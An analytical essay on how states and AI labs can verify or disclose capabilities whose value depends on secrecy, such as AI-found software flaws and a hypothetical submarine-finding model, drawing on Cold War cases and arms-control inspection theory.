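# Verifying AI capabilities whose strategic value depends on staying hidden

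## Capabilities that lose value when they become known

A clandestine capability is an ability that works less well once an adversary knows of it, such as reading a rival's broken code or exploiting an unreported flaw in its software. AI models are adding to these capabilities. They now find software flaws by the hundred, and a model that could detect the trace of a submarine in ocean data would be worth a great deal to a navy. The holder of such a capability may want to convince somebody that it is real, and others may want proof that it does not exist. Inspection would ordinarily settle either question, but inspecting a clandestine capability exposes it and so reduces its value. Verifying one therefore means establishing that a claim about a secret is true while revealing as little of the secret as possible.

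All military operations gain from surprise, but some capabilities may not work at all once the enemy learns of them. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) distinguish these clandestine capabilities from a new tank or missile, which still functions after it is discovered. A clandestine capability depends on a weakness that the adversary can repair. Long said on the podcast of the journal International Security (2021) that the military utility of such a capability "may go to zero" after the repair.

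The Doomsday Machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* is the opposite case. It will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, whether or not anyone knows about it. But it can deter the attack only if the Americans know about it, and the Soviets have not told them. In *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Lewis (1989) took from the same film the general rule that a truly hidden capability cannot deter. Some forces need both publicity and secrecy. A fleet of nuclear-missile submarines deters because its existence is known, but its locations must stay secret for it to survive a first strike.

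### Countermeasures, imitation and spoiled tests

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind Android phones and much of the cloud. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 distinct flaws, each of which let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and a patch for every one. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, puts the cost of the run at about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. An intelligence agency that had been saving one of those flaws for its own use would lose it on the day its target installed the patch. This kind of loss, by countermeasure, can happen very quickly in software.

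Physical capabilities take longer to lose their value once they become known. During the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and hid this for fear that the Soviets would build quieter boats. John Walker's spy ring inside the US Navy later gave the secret away. According to Long, the Soviets responded with much longer-range missiles and kept their submarines close to home, where they could protect them, and the Americans needed years to regain part of what they had lost. The leak may not have been the only cause. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's later work, attributed the same retreat to improving technology on both sides and a longstanding Soviet preference for defence. Either way, secrecy only delays the loss of such an advantage. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, called capabilities of this kind "perishable".

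A military AI model can also have a weakness that an adversary exploits. Imagine a model that directs a warship's guns against incoming drones. If an adversary learns that the model always fires first at whatever is closing fastest, it can send cheap, fast decoys ahead of slow armed drones. The adversary only needs to know how the model behaves and where that behaviour goes wrong; it doesn't have to repair anything of its own. With a copy of the model, it could rehearse the attack thousands of times before launching it. The navy could retrain the model, but only if it found out that the adversary had understood it.

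A capability can also lose value through imitation, even though it still works. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computing power. If a rival learns the method and uses it too, the laboratory loses its lead, although its models are as good as before. The rival can learn such a secret without seeing any leaked documents. A writer for the trade publication Airforce Technology pointed out that using a technology leaves traces from which an adversary can copy or defeat it, and gave the example of the drones that Syria and Hezbollah deployed against Israel in the 2006 Lebanon war. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated this risk of diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange on Green and Long's work.

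One discovery can lose value in both ways. In a sample of 166 of its Linux exploits, OpenAI found ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. It published the number of flaws and the cost of finding them, but withheld the techniques. This was sensible because a patch fixes a flaw, but anyone who copies a technique may be able to use it against flaws that nobody has patched yet.

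A test can lose its value even without an adversary. A private benchmark is a set of questions that its owner keeps unpublished so that a model's score reflects what the model can do. If the questions get into the training data, the model can answer from memory and the score means little, but the owner may not notice. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in testing a new model at Anthropic. Published software flaws made poor test questions because the researchers could not easily tell whether the model had worked out a solution or remembered it. They had the model look for unreported flaws instead, and it found, among others, a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash remote machines running the OpenBSD operating system. Such a test works only once, and the OpenBSD bug was no use for testing later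 models after Anthropic had explained it in full.

### Levels of disclosure

How much value a capability loses through disclosure depends on how much of the secret is revealed. Holmes objected to treating concealment and revelation as an either/or choice, and Lewis had remarked three decades earlier that a deliberate revelation need not cover every attribute of a system. Disclosure has five levels worth distinguishing: that a capability exists, what it affects, how well it works, how it works, and the capability itself.

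Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, show what is lost at each level of disclosure. The security company Calif found one of them with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, found both independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the next two months, in which maintainers, researchers and security firms prepared fixes and protections before the flaws were made public. These defenders held the secret and had to finish before attackers learned of the flaws. A spy agency that held the same flaws as weapons would have to keep them from the maintainers instead, but it would lose its advantage through the same levels of disclosure.

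1. *That it exists.* Attackers who hear only that somebody has found a critical flaw in widely used software learn that searching pays, but not where to search. Carlini and colleagues stayed close to this level with one unpatched flaw. They placed it in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs apart from another's, and did not name the product.
2. *What it affects.* The word "PHP" shrinks the search from all software to one body of code. "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability," OpenAI wrote in the response plan that Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarised. The plan gives each participant only what its job requires.
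3. *How well it works.* On 20 October 2026, two days before the planned release, screenshots about the flaws began to spread. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, confirmed that the rumours had the severity right: an attacker with no password could run code on a server before the website's own program had executed a line. Most other details were wrong, and the stopgap that worked went unmentioned. Attackers learned that the flaw deserved their full attention, while defenders learned little that they could use.
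4. *How it works.* A patch gives this away to anyone who compares the code before and after. PHP brought its release forward to 21 October, and mass activity by attackers began shortly afterwards, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported. Attackers have since automated the comparison. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, described a system that Google found on an exposed server: it checks popular web applications after every patch announcement, drafts an exploit and runs it, with no person involved.
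5. *The thing itself.* A working exploit leaves the attacker nothing to do but aim it. OpenAI's plan does allow for sharing one, with participants whose work needs it.

The first attacks on PHP came on 17 October, three days before the screenshots. Someone may have leaked information, or someone may have found a flaw independently, as Wiz had. Such rediscovery limits how long a secret can last, even if everyone who knows it keeps it.

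Holmes advised governments to reveal what a weapon can do and hide its technical data, which amounts to stopping after the third level. This seems to have worked for stealth aircraft. According to Green and Long, the Soviets knew in the 1980s that American stealth was real, though the United States fed them false details about it, and in 1988 the CIA still saw no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. The advice is much weaker for software flaws, because AI models can often get from the second level to the fourth by themselves. In the Linux run, one group of agents picked out the 7 per cent of the code most worth auditing. A second group reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, and triage agents reproduced 1,724 of them in another 30 hours. A defender who hears that somebody holds a secret Linux exploit, and who has a comparable model, can now run a search on that scale. The search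 might find hundreds of other flaws and miss the one the exploit uses, but a defender who patches hundreds has a fair chance of patching that one too.

### The submarine-finding model

In a hypothetical case, state A has trained a model that can locate state B's missile submarines from sonar recordings and satellite data. B relies on those submarines to strike back after a nuclear attack. *The War Beneath the Seas* (1985), a press article from the time of the Walker affair, called submarines the only leg of the nuclear triad (submarines, bombers and land-based missiles) considered invulnerable, since they can hide for months. That confidence was probably too high even then. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an essay on nuclear intelligence, the United States developed substantial means of tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War.

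B would change its submarines' patrol routes if it learned only the first two levels of disclosure, that A has a model and that the model finds submarines. A's training data might not apply to the new routes. If B also learned how accurate the model is, it would know how urgently it needed to respond. If it learned the method, it would know which trace to suppress, whether engine noise or something in the wake. With a copy of the model, B could test routes until it found some where the model misses its submarines.

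In this kind of check, the prover makes a claim about something secret and the verifier checks it. Anthropic was a prover in April 2026, when Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found because nobody had patched them yet, and so conceded that some of their claims were difficult to verify. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, describes the verifier's position, in which the public had seen spectacular successes but had remarkably little with which to judge the company's decision.

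Collateral information is whatever a verifier learns beyond the answer to the agreed question. Suppose B asks whether A can locate a submarine to within ten kilometres, and learns both that A can and which stretch of seabed A listens from. Only the listening location is collateral information. A careful procedure can keep that location from B, but it cannot undo the effect of B learning that A has the capability.

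A may want to prove to B that it has the model, perhaps to win a concession. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states are more likely to signal in this way when the capability can be duplicated and the adversary may be unable to respond. A bare assertion will look like a bluff, but one good demonstration could settle the question, because B knows where its submarines are and can easily check A's answer. Once B believes the claim, however, it will start moving its submarines, and A cannot prevent this. At best, A gives away the locations used in the demonstration but keeps its method secret.

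B may instead want assurance that A has no such model. A is again the prover, but it must now prove a negative, which no demonstration can do. If A's analysts fail to find a submarine in front of B's inspectors, they may have no model or they may be hiding one. To rule out a hidden model, B would have to learn something about every computer on which A could train or store one, and most of that information would be about systems unrelated to submarines. B might also have to reveal secrets of its own, because setting a realistic test could require giving A recordings of B's submarines.

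An ally of A may want the positions of B's submarines without the model that produced them. The ally, unlike B, does not know where the submarines are, so it cannot check a reported position before risking ships on it. It also needs to know whether the reports will stay reliable for months, which one successful demonstration would not show. A does not fear the ally, but B can learn what the ally knows or infer it from what the ally does. Codebreakers have long had this problem, because acting on a decoded message can reveal to the enemy that its code has been broken, as a writer in Armed Forces Journal noted. Long described multinational planning in which a few nations see the sensitive capability and give finished plans to the rest, and called it very challenging. The arrangement is awkward even within one government. Green and Long reported that in classified American war games, many players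 learn only that such capabilities, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exist and will work.

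## When the holder of a secret capability gains by revealing it

State A can't use a submarine-finding model to win concessions from state B unless B knows about it, but the model may stop working once B knows. One response is to keep such capabilities secret until wartime. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), a report for the think tank CSIS, attributes this view to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who thought new military technology was most useful as a surprise in war. Green and Long accept that revealing a clandestine capability can destroy it, but argue that in a long peacetime rivalry the holder may still gain more than it loses by revealing it.

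Green and Long start from how states bargain. A rival concedes according to the power it thinks it faces, so a hidden advantage wins no concessions. If two rivals both hide their best weapons, each may expect to win a war, and deterrence is more likely to fail. Revealing the advantage corrects the rival's estimate but also alerts it to a weakness that it can repair. The holder loses more by revealing some capabilities than others, so Green and Long expect more signalling when the holder could duplicate the capability, meaning do the same job in another way, and the adversary may be unable to respond. A rival's ability to copy the capability would be a reason to stay silent.

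The holder gains by revealing the capability if G > q(V − S), where G is the political gain, V is what the capability is worth while it stays secret, S is what the holder's substitutes are worth, and q is the chance that the rival repairs the weakness while it still matters. If V is 100, S is 80 and q is one half, the expected loss, q(V − S), is only 10, and a modest concession outweighs it. If V is still 100 but the holder has no substitute and the rival will almost certainly find a fix, the expected loss is close to 100.

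The gain from revealing a capability also depends on timing. In International Security's *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), the podcast on their article, Long said that a state fighting a major war will simply use what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness and return to the same dispute in two years. Long thinks the holder does best by revealing in peacetime, when its gains can last, because a rival that has spent ten years' budget on the wrong submarines can't get the money back.

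### What the Cold War cases show

| | Rival can repair the weakness quickly | Rival would need years |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder has no substitute** | Conceal: submarine tracking in the 1960s; CANOPY WING | Unclear |
| **Holder has substitutes** | Unclear | Reveal: the Korean airliner intercepts |

American submarine tracking in the 1960s met neither condition for revealing. It warned the United States of Soviet war plans in a way few other sources could, and American officials expected the Soviets to fix the problem easily. By the 1980s the Americans had regained much of the advantage they had lost to John Walker's spy ring, and this time they talked about it, even in testimony to Congress. Long attributed the change to the second condition, saying the Navy had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines however much they learned. A former policymaker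 told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that "the mountain" of American military industry was too high to climb.

Long judged the campaign fairly effective, but the policymaker's remark is evidence of what the Americans intended, with little bearing on what the Soviets concluded. The timing is also awkward if Soviet submarines were catching up in quietness, because American admirals were then advertising a shrinking lead. A history of submarine hunting, *cold war asw*, labels 1960 to 1980 "the Happy Time" and the 1980s "Acoustic Parity". Advertising the lead at that point could have been a mistake, or a sensible way to use it while it lasted.

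In the 1960s case, the Soviets escaped the tracking with longer-range missiles, not with the quieter submarines the Americans had feared. To estimate how well a rival can respond, the holder has to consider every way around the capability, including ways that leave the original weakness in place.

Green and Long's earlier essay gives two shorter cases. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the vulnerability cheaply, and the United States kept the programme secret. In 1983, by contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The interception method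 was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. The gain was also permanent, since the Soviets could not make the world forget the recordings.

These cases fit the theory, but the researchers who proposed it chose them, and nobody can compare them with the secrets that states have kept successfully. Jensen similarly complains that the whole historical record is uneven because most states conceal or exaggerate their power.

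### The risk that the technology spreads

In the exchange by Allison and colleagues, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argued against Green and Long that revealing a capability risks imitation. A state with three ways to track submarines loses little if its rival defeats one of them, but it loses a great deal if the rival acquires the same method and uses it to track the state's own submarines. Third countries may also observe what is revealed.

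The theory can accommodate part of this objection by treating imitation as one more way for an adversary to respond. The objection is also weaker because knowing about a weapon is far from being able to build it. The Soviets read about American stealth research in the press in 1975. Nine years later, according to documents Mahnken cites, the CIA thought any Soviet stealth programme was probably in its very early stages.

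AI models may be easier to imitate, because a rival can train its own model on their answers, a technique called distillation. CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026) notes a debate in Washington over whether Chinese use of distillation is a major security threat or a manageable technical problem. Distillation requires access to the answers, so a company that sells access to its model exposes it to this risk. A navy can announce a submarine-finding model without doing so, as long as it lets nobody query it.

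### Revealing a weapon to make a rival spend

A holder can also reveal a capability to provoke a rival into an expensive response. The United States openly developed the B-1 bomber, which was meant to fly beneath Soviet radar. American strategists knew that the Soviet Union had spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons until the early 1960s. They expected the B-1 to push Moscow into buying still more interceptors and missiles, leaving it less money for offensive forces. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that America's ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had already forced the Soviets to invest more than $120 billion in air defence. He was defending his budget, so the figure deserves some caution.

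In August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology, but he did not say that it was building an operational aircraft, the F-117 stealth fighter. The F-117 entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon hid it for five more years before announcing it. Soviet air defence spending still rose by 8 per cent a year after the deployment, so the United States got some of the reaction it wanted while the aircraft was officially secret. Electoral politics influenced both announcements, a factor missing from a theory in which a state weighs military loss against diplomatic gain. Brown made his partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1, and the Reagan administration waited until just after the 1988 election to make its own.

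The Air Force ranked security above performance for the B-2 stealth bomber, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the cost. Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective in battle, because a weapon that nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may perform badly or not work at all. The French army developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secretly in the 1860s that it had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Holmes criticised Green and Long for leaving out this drawback of secrecy.

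Mahnken lists five things to consider before revealing a capability: how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how fast the rival can counter it, how much effort that will take, and how easily the holder can take the next step. Judging most of these takes good intelligence, and few holders of a secret will know their rival as well as the United States did in the case of stealth. It had a spy, Adolf Tolkachev, in a Soviet radar design bureau from 1977 to 1985, and a 1985 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would stay vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade.

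### Revealing in a crisis

Jensen uses a formal CSIS model of a crisis between two states to identify three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense. A much stronger state can reveal the weapon instead of moving its forces if its rival has underestimated the difference in strength. When the states are evenly matched, revealing the weapon can make a reckless opponent reconsider. And a state whose forces have done badly in another war can reveal a new weapon to repair its reputation, as Jensen expects Russia to do after its losses in Ukraine.

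Lewis doubted in 1989 that revealing a secret capability in a crisis would often be worthwhile. Technical news impresses expert analysts low in the hierarchy, but its significance may be distorted before it reaches the leaders who decide. Those leaders usually have political reasons for the crisis, which a new weapon does not remove. Even if they back down, the rivalry continues and they start work on a countermeasure. Jensen's model requires the rival to notice the revelation and revise its estimate of the military balance, a step Lewis doubted. Lewis's case is stronger than Jensen's for clandestine capabilities, because a rival may soon fix a software flaw that has been revealed to it, whereas a state that reveals a new missile still has the missile.

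### Why a bare announcement proves little

All these strategies fail if the rival thinks the holder is bluffing, and it has reason to think so. Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, so a state without the capability also gains by claiming to have it. Suppose state B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that state A has a model that can find submarines. If A would announce the model whether or not it existed, the announcement should not change B's estimate. More generally, if p is B's initial estimate, a is the chance that A would announce a real model, and b is the chance that A would announce one it didn't have, B's new estimate should be pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). The announcement should raise B's estimate only to the extent that b is smaller than a.

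States sometimes bluff about their military capabilities. At the 1955 Aviation Day parade, the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 bombers past in a way that made them look like many more. In June 1984, the United States reported that an interceptor had destroyed an incoming missile in the fourth test of the Homing Overlay Experiment. According to Mahnken, the tests were part of an effort to deceive the Soviets about American progress in missile defence. The organisers had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but the first three interceptors missed by too much. For the fourth test, they removed the explosives and illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find. The interceptor did hit the target, so even a real demonstration can mislead when the prover controls the conditions.

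A costly signal is more convincing if it costs a bluffer more than it costs a state that has the capability. It should cost the bluffer more than being believed is worth, and the capable state less. Spending a lot of money is not enough, since a parade of dummy missiles may cost as much as a parade of real ones. A bluff can also make later signals less believable. Mahnken suggests that the United States might hint at capabilities that do not exist, but Lewis warned against becoming known as an "inveterate schemer" whose revelations the adversary dismisses.

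A signal that can be checked may convince even if it takes little effort to send, because a bluffer would fail the check. Suppose one of B's submarines is somewhere in a million square kilometres of ocean, and A must name its position to within ten kilometres. A random guess would succeed about once in 3,200 attempts. If B initially saw a 10 per cent chance that A wasn't guessing, a correct answer should raise that to more than 99 per cent. B still wouldn't know that a model had found the submarine, because a spy in B's naval headquarters could have supplied the position. To show that it has found a software flaw, A could break into a machine that the verifier has prepared, but the verifier may then learn the method by recording the attack. Zero-knowledge proofs are an attempt to prevent this by convincing a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

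### The submarine-finding model and the software flaw

Holmes wanted Green and Long to say what their argument means for submarines today, when China is deploying its first serious fleet of nuclear-powered missile submarines and North Korea is experimenting with undersea nuclear forces. For a submarine-finding model, the two conditions sometimes make the choice clear. If the model is A's only means of finding B's submarines, and B could escape it by changing patrol routes, A should keep it secret. If the model detects a noise that B could remove only by building new submarines, and A has other ways to track them, A loses little by revealing it.

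But A may not know which of these models it has. The US Navy of the 1980s had reasons to think that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines. But a neural network trained on thousands of recordings might rely on the sound of a propeller or on B's habit of patrolling certain waters, and its accuracy in tests might be the same either way. B would need years to change the sound of its propellers and perhaps a week to change its patrols. A second copy of the model would not be a substitute, because the same change in B's behaviour would defeat both copies. A different model trained on the same recordings might well fail too.

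The conditions also leave out the danger that B's response could pose to A. Mahnken suggests that the United States might benefit if its competitors worried about their nuclear deterrent and moved money from conventional forces into protecting it. But B might instead build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner, which would make A less safe.

An agency that found a flaw in a rival's software used to have a strong reason to keep it secret, because the search could take months and the rival could patch the flaw in a day. But exploits cost so little in OpenAI's Linux run that the holder of such an AI model can apparently replace a lost flaw cheaply. The capability worth protecting is then the model, and its owner can reveal flaws to prove what the model can do. OpenAI did something like this when it reported hundreds of Linux flaws along with their patches. A company without a comparable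 model would have struggled to find so many genuine flaws.

An agency that wants to keep using its flaws is in a harder position, because its rival can search the same code that its replacements come from. Suppose the agency holds 20 flaws in one program and reveals one to make a threat credible. The rival then runs its own model on the program and patches 60 per cent of the flaws there. If the two models' findings are unrelated, each of the agency's remaining 19 flaws has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, and the agency can expect to keep seven or eight. If the models tend to find the same flaws, it may keep none. The PHP case suggests that the overlap can be large, since Wiz independently found both flaws. Neither side can measure the overlap without seeing the other's list.

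## Why inspection can cost more security than it provides

If the agency and its rival showed each other their lists of flaws, they would immediately see which flaws were on both lists, but each could then patch everything on the other's list. Weapons inspections have the same drawback. An inspector who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns things that would help in attacking the base. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

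States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often save much of this money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely reach such agreements. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side look wherever it likes, and they try to explain why an honest state would refuse.

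### The two conditions for a deal

In the model, an arming state could build a new weapon, and a monitoring state wants to prevent this. Each round, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or offers a peaceful settlement. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. It can then secretly invest in the weapon. If the investment succeeds, the arming state can demand better terms from then on. Monitoring may miss a violation but never produces a false alarm.

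In an arms control deal, the monitoring state offers generous terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future rounds, the arming state will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret investment succeeds in one round, τ is the chance that monitoring detects one that has not yet succeeded, and S is the reward that the cheat would lose. G is what the weapon is worth compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the investment. The left side is the expected penalty, which the cheat incurs if the weapon appears or monitors find the project first. Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough τ the transparency requirement.

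If monitoring reveals too much about the arming state, the monitoring state will do better by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the deal. It can promise not to exploit what it learns, but nothing forces it to keep that promise. The arming state foresees this and limits access. A deal that depends on inspection is therefore possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating and still safe to give.

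The model implies that if monitoring revealed only violations, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was. The arming state could allow more monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile, without becoming less secure. States can also avoid the trade-off when satellites and spies are enough to detect cheating without inspectors.

An invented example shows how the two requirements can conflict. It simplifies the model by treating leaked information as a direct loss to the inspected state. Suppose that the state gains 20 by cheating and loses 50 if it is caught. It has no net expected gain from cheating if the chance of detection is at least 20/50, or 0.4. Let x be both the intensity of inspection and the chance of detection. The state gains 12 from the deal but loses 100x² through the collateral information that inspectors pick up.

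The state will accept inspection only if the loss from leakage, 100x², is no more than 12, so the inspection intensity x cannot exceed about 0.35. The inspectors need at least 0.40, where the loss would be 16, so no deal is possible. If a better procedure halves the leakage to 50x², the state can accept an intensity of up to about 0.49. Any intensity from 0.40 to 0.49 will then work, even though the temptation to cheat has not changed.

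### The inspections of Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, inspected Iraq to verify that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that no longer existed.

The United States could not have settled the question with its own intelligence. Iraq had hidden the progress of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders discovered what was still hidden only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 2002 American intelligence agencies expected Iraq to conceal its work so well that the lack of direct evidence did little to reassure them.

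Thorough inspections would have had to include Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors would also have had to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Information about the palaces or the office would have been useful to an assassin. A neutral inspectorate can in principle protect such information by reporting only whether a state has complied, but the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

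Coe and Vaynman draw much of this evidence from research by Gregory Koblentz. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the Special Security Office or similar sites. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Koblentz found no evidence for the widely held alternative view that Saddam kept the world guessing to deter Iran, and a good deal against it.

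Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. But Saddam feared for his regime, which gave him a reason to refuse whether or not he had weapons, so the refusals proved little. Some intelligence analysts raised this possibility at the time.

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear for the regime's safety explains which inspections Iraq obstructed. The evidence for this is better than for their broader conclusion that, if inspections had posed no danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the war would not have happened. That conclusion probably goes too far, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have made that difficult.

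A state can gain as much from hiding weakness as from hiding strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and might have stopped believing in it if inspectors had revealed the shortages. The same powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

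### Which technologies states can inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain such differences with two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more. When integration is high, they learn more about things outside the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies and found roughly this pattern:

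| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Examples | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Limits, with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Production of nuclear material | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Warships, aircraft | Limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
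| Hard to tell apart | High | Cyber weapons, drones | Almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". Only five of their cases fall in it, so the evidence is thin. The one agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has had serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons show how a negotiation can fail in the dead zone. In the late 1970s the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted the shuttle was not a weapon, but could not find an acceptable way for the Soviets to check.

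A technology can also become easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile limits of the 1970s, after talks on a freeze had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spaceflight. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two programmes apart. The explanations are compatible, because satellite photographs are little help in identifying missiles that look the same as space rockets.

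Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military model and a civilian one may differ only in their code, and many other military and commercial systems will depend on similar code. State A's model for finding submarines could run on the same chips as a model that listens for whales. If state B's inspectors examined the model closely enough to tell which kind it was, they might learn how A processes all its sonar.

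The computers used for AI are easier to find than the models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on verifying AI agreements, describes a large training cluster as an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and thousands of advanced chips. Outsiders can often locate such a cluster, but they cannot see what it is computing. They also cannot easily tell its uses apart, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

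Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of which AI they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. This drawback is especially serious for clandestine capabilities, because one state could track another's submarines for years without doing anything the other would notice.

### Control over what inspectors learn

Some leakage is unavoidable. If a treaty requires a state to reveal where its bases are, the other side gains a list of targets. But inspectors also pick up much that they don't need, and the parties can try to prevent this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that they need demonstrable control over information, which means that the monitoring tool must collect only what the parties have agreed and the inspected state must be able to confirm this.

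The host can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around. It can confiscate the inspector's notes, but cannot check what the inspector remembers. This is a practical concern, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted. A mounted camera is better because the parties can fix its resolution and line of sight.

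Vaynman expects AI to do badly by this standard when a verifier uses it as a monitoring tool. To show that an image-analysis system looks only for banned missiles, the verifier would have to reveal how the system works. Its armed forces may use the same algorithms elsewhere, so revealing them could expose military secrets. Even the developers of a neural network may be unable to explain what it detects. Vaynman suggests that rivals could build a specialised tool together from scratch. Otherwise, cameras and human observers may remain the main tools of inspection, because everyone understands what they can see.

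### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley goes further and argues that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every AI training run above a certain size. Even brief reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are, particularly if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Fearing this, each state would restrict the data it provides, which would make the other less certain of compliance and lead it to ask for more access. Better analysis could recover some of the lost certainty, but it would also reveal more secrets from the same data.

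In the invented example with halved leakage, the inspectors needed an intensity of 0.40, at which the loss from leakage was 8. If better analysis doubles both detection and leakage at every intensity, the inspectors need an intensity of only 0.20 and the loss falls to 4, which makes agreement easier. If the analysis doubles leakage but improves detection by only a tenth, they need an intensity of about 0.36 and the loss rises to about 13. That exceeds the deal's value of 12, so the deal fails.

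Daley's claim therefore holds only when analysis improves spying considerably more than it improves detection. The required gap depends on the assumption that leakage grows with the square of intensity. If leakage grew in direct proportion to intensity, doubling the effectiveness of both spying and detection would make no difference.

There are two reasons to expect AI inspections to reduce security more than they improve it. Once inspectors can reliably detect a large training run, better analysis adds little to their main task, but it may still help them find new uses for the rest of the data. The inspected state must also consider what future systems could extract from stored records, even though the verifier can count only on the tools it has now.

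But the feedback loop applies only to monitoring that needs the other side's cooperation. If AI makes satellite images informative enough, a verifier may not need to ask for access. Vaynman expects AI to help with this kind of monitoring but to make agreements less likely overall. Daley's warning is plausible, but he gives no example of a negotiation that failed because analysis had improved.

### How much verification is adequate

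Politicians can also prevent a deal by demanding more certainty. In the example, inspectors needed a detection rate of 0.40. If a legislature insisted on 0.50, even the deal with halved leakage would fail, because the inspected state could tolerate no more than 0.49. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that calling verification "adequate" is a political judgement. Even when scientists can measure what an instrument misses, governments still have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

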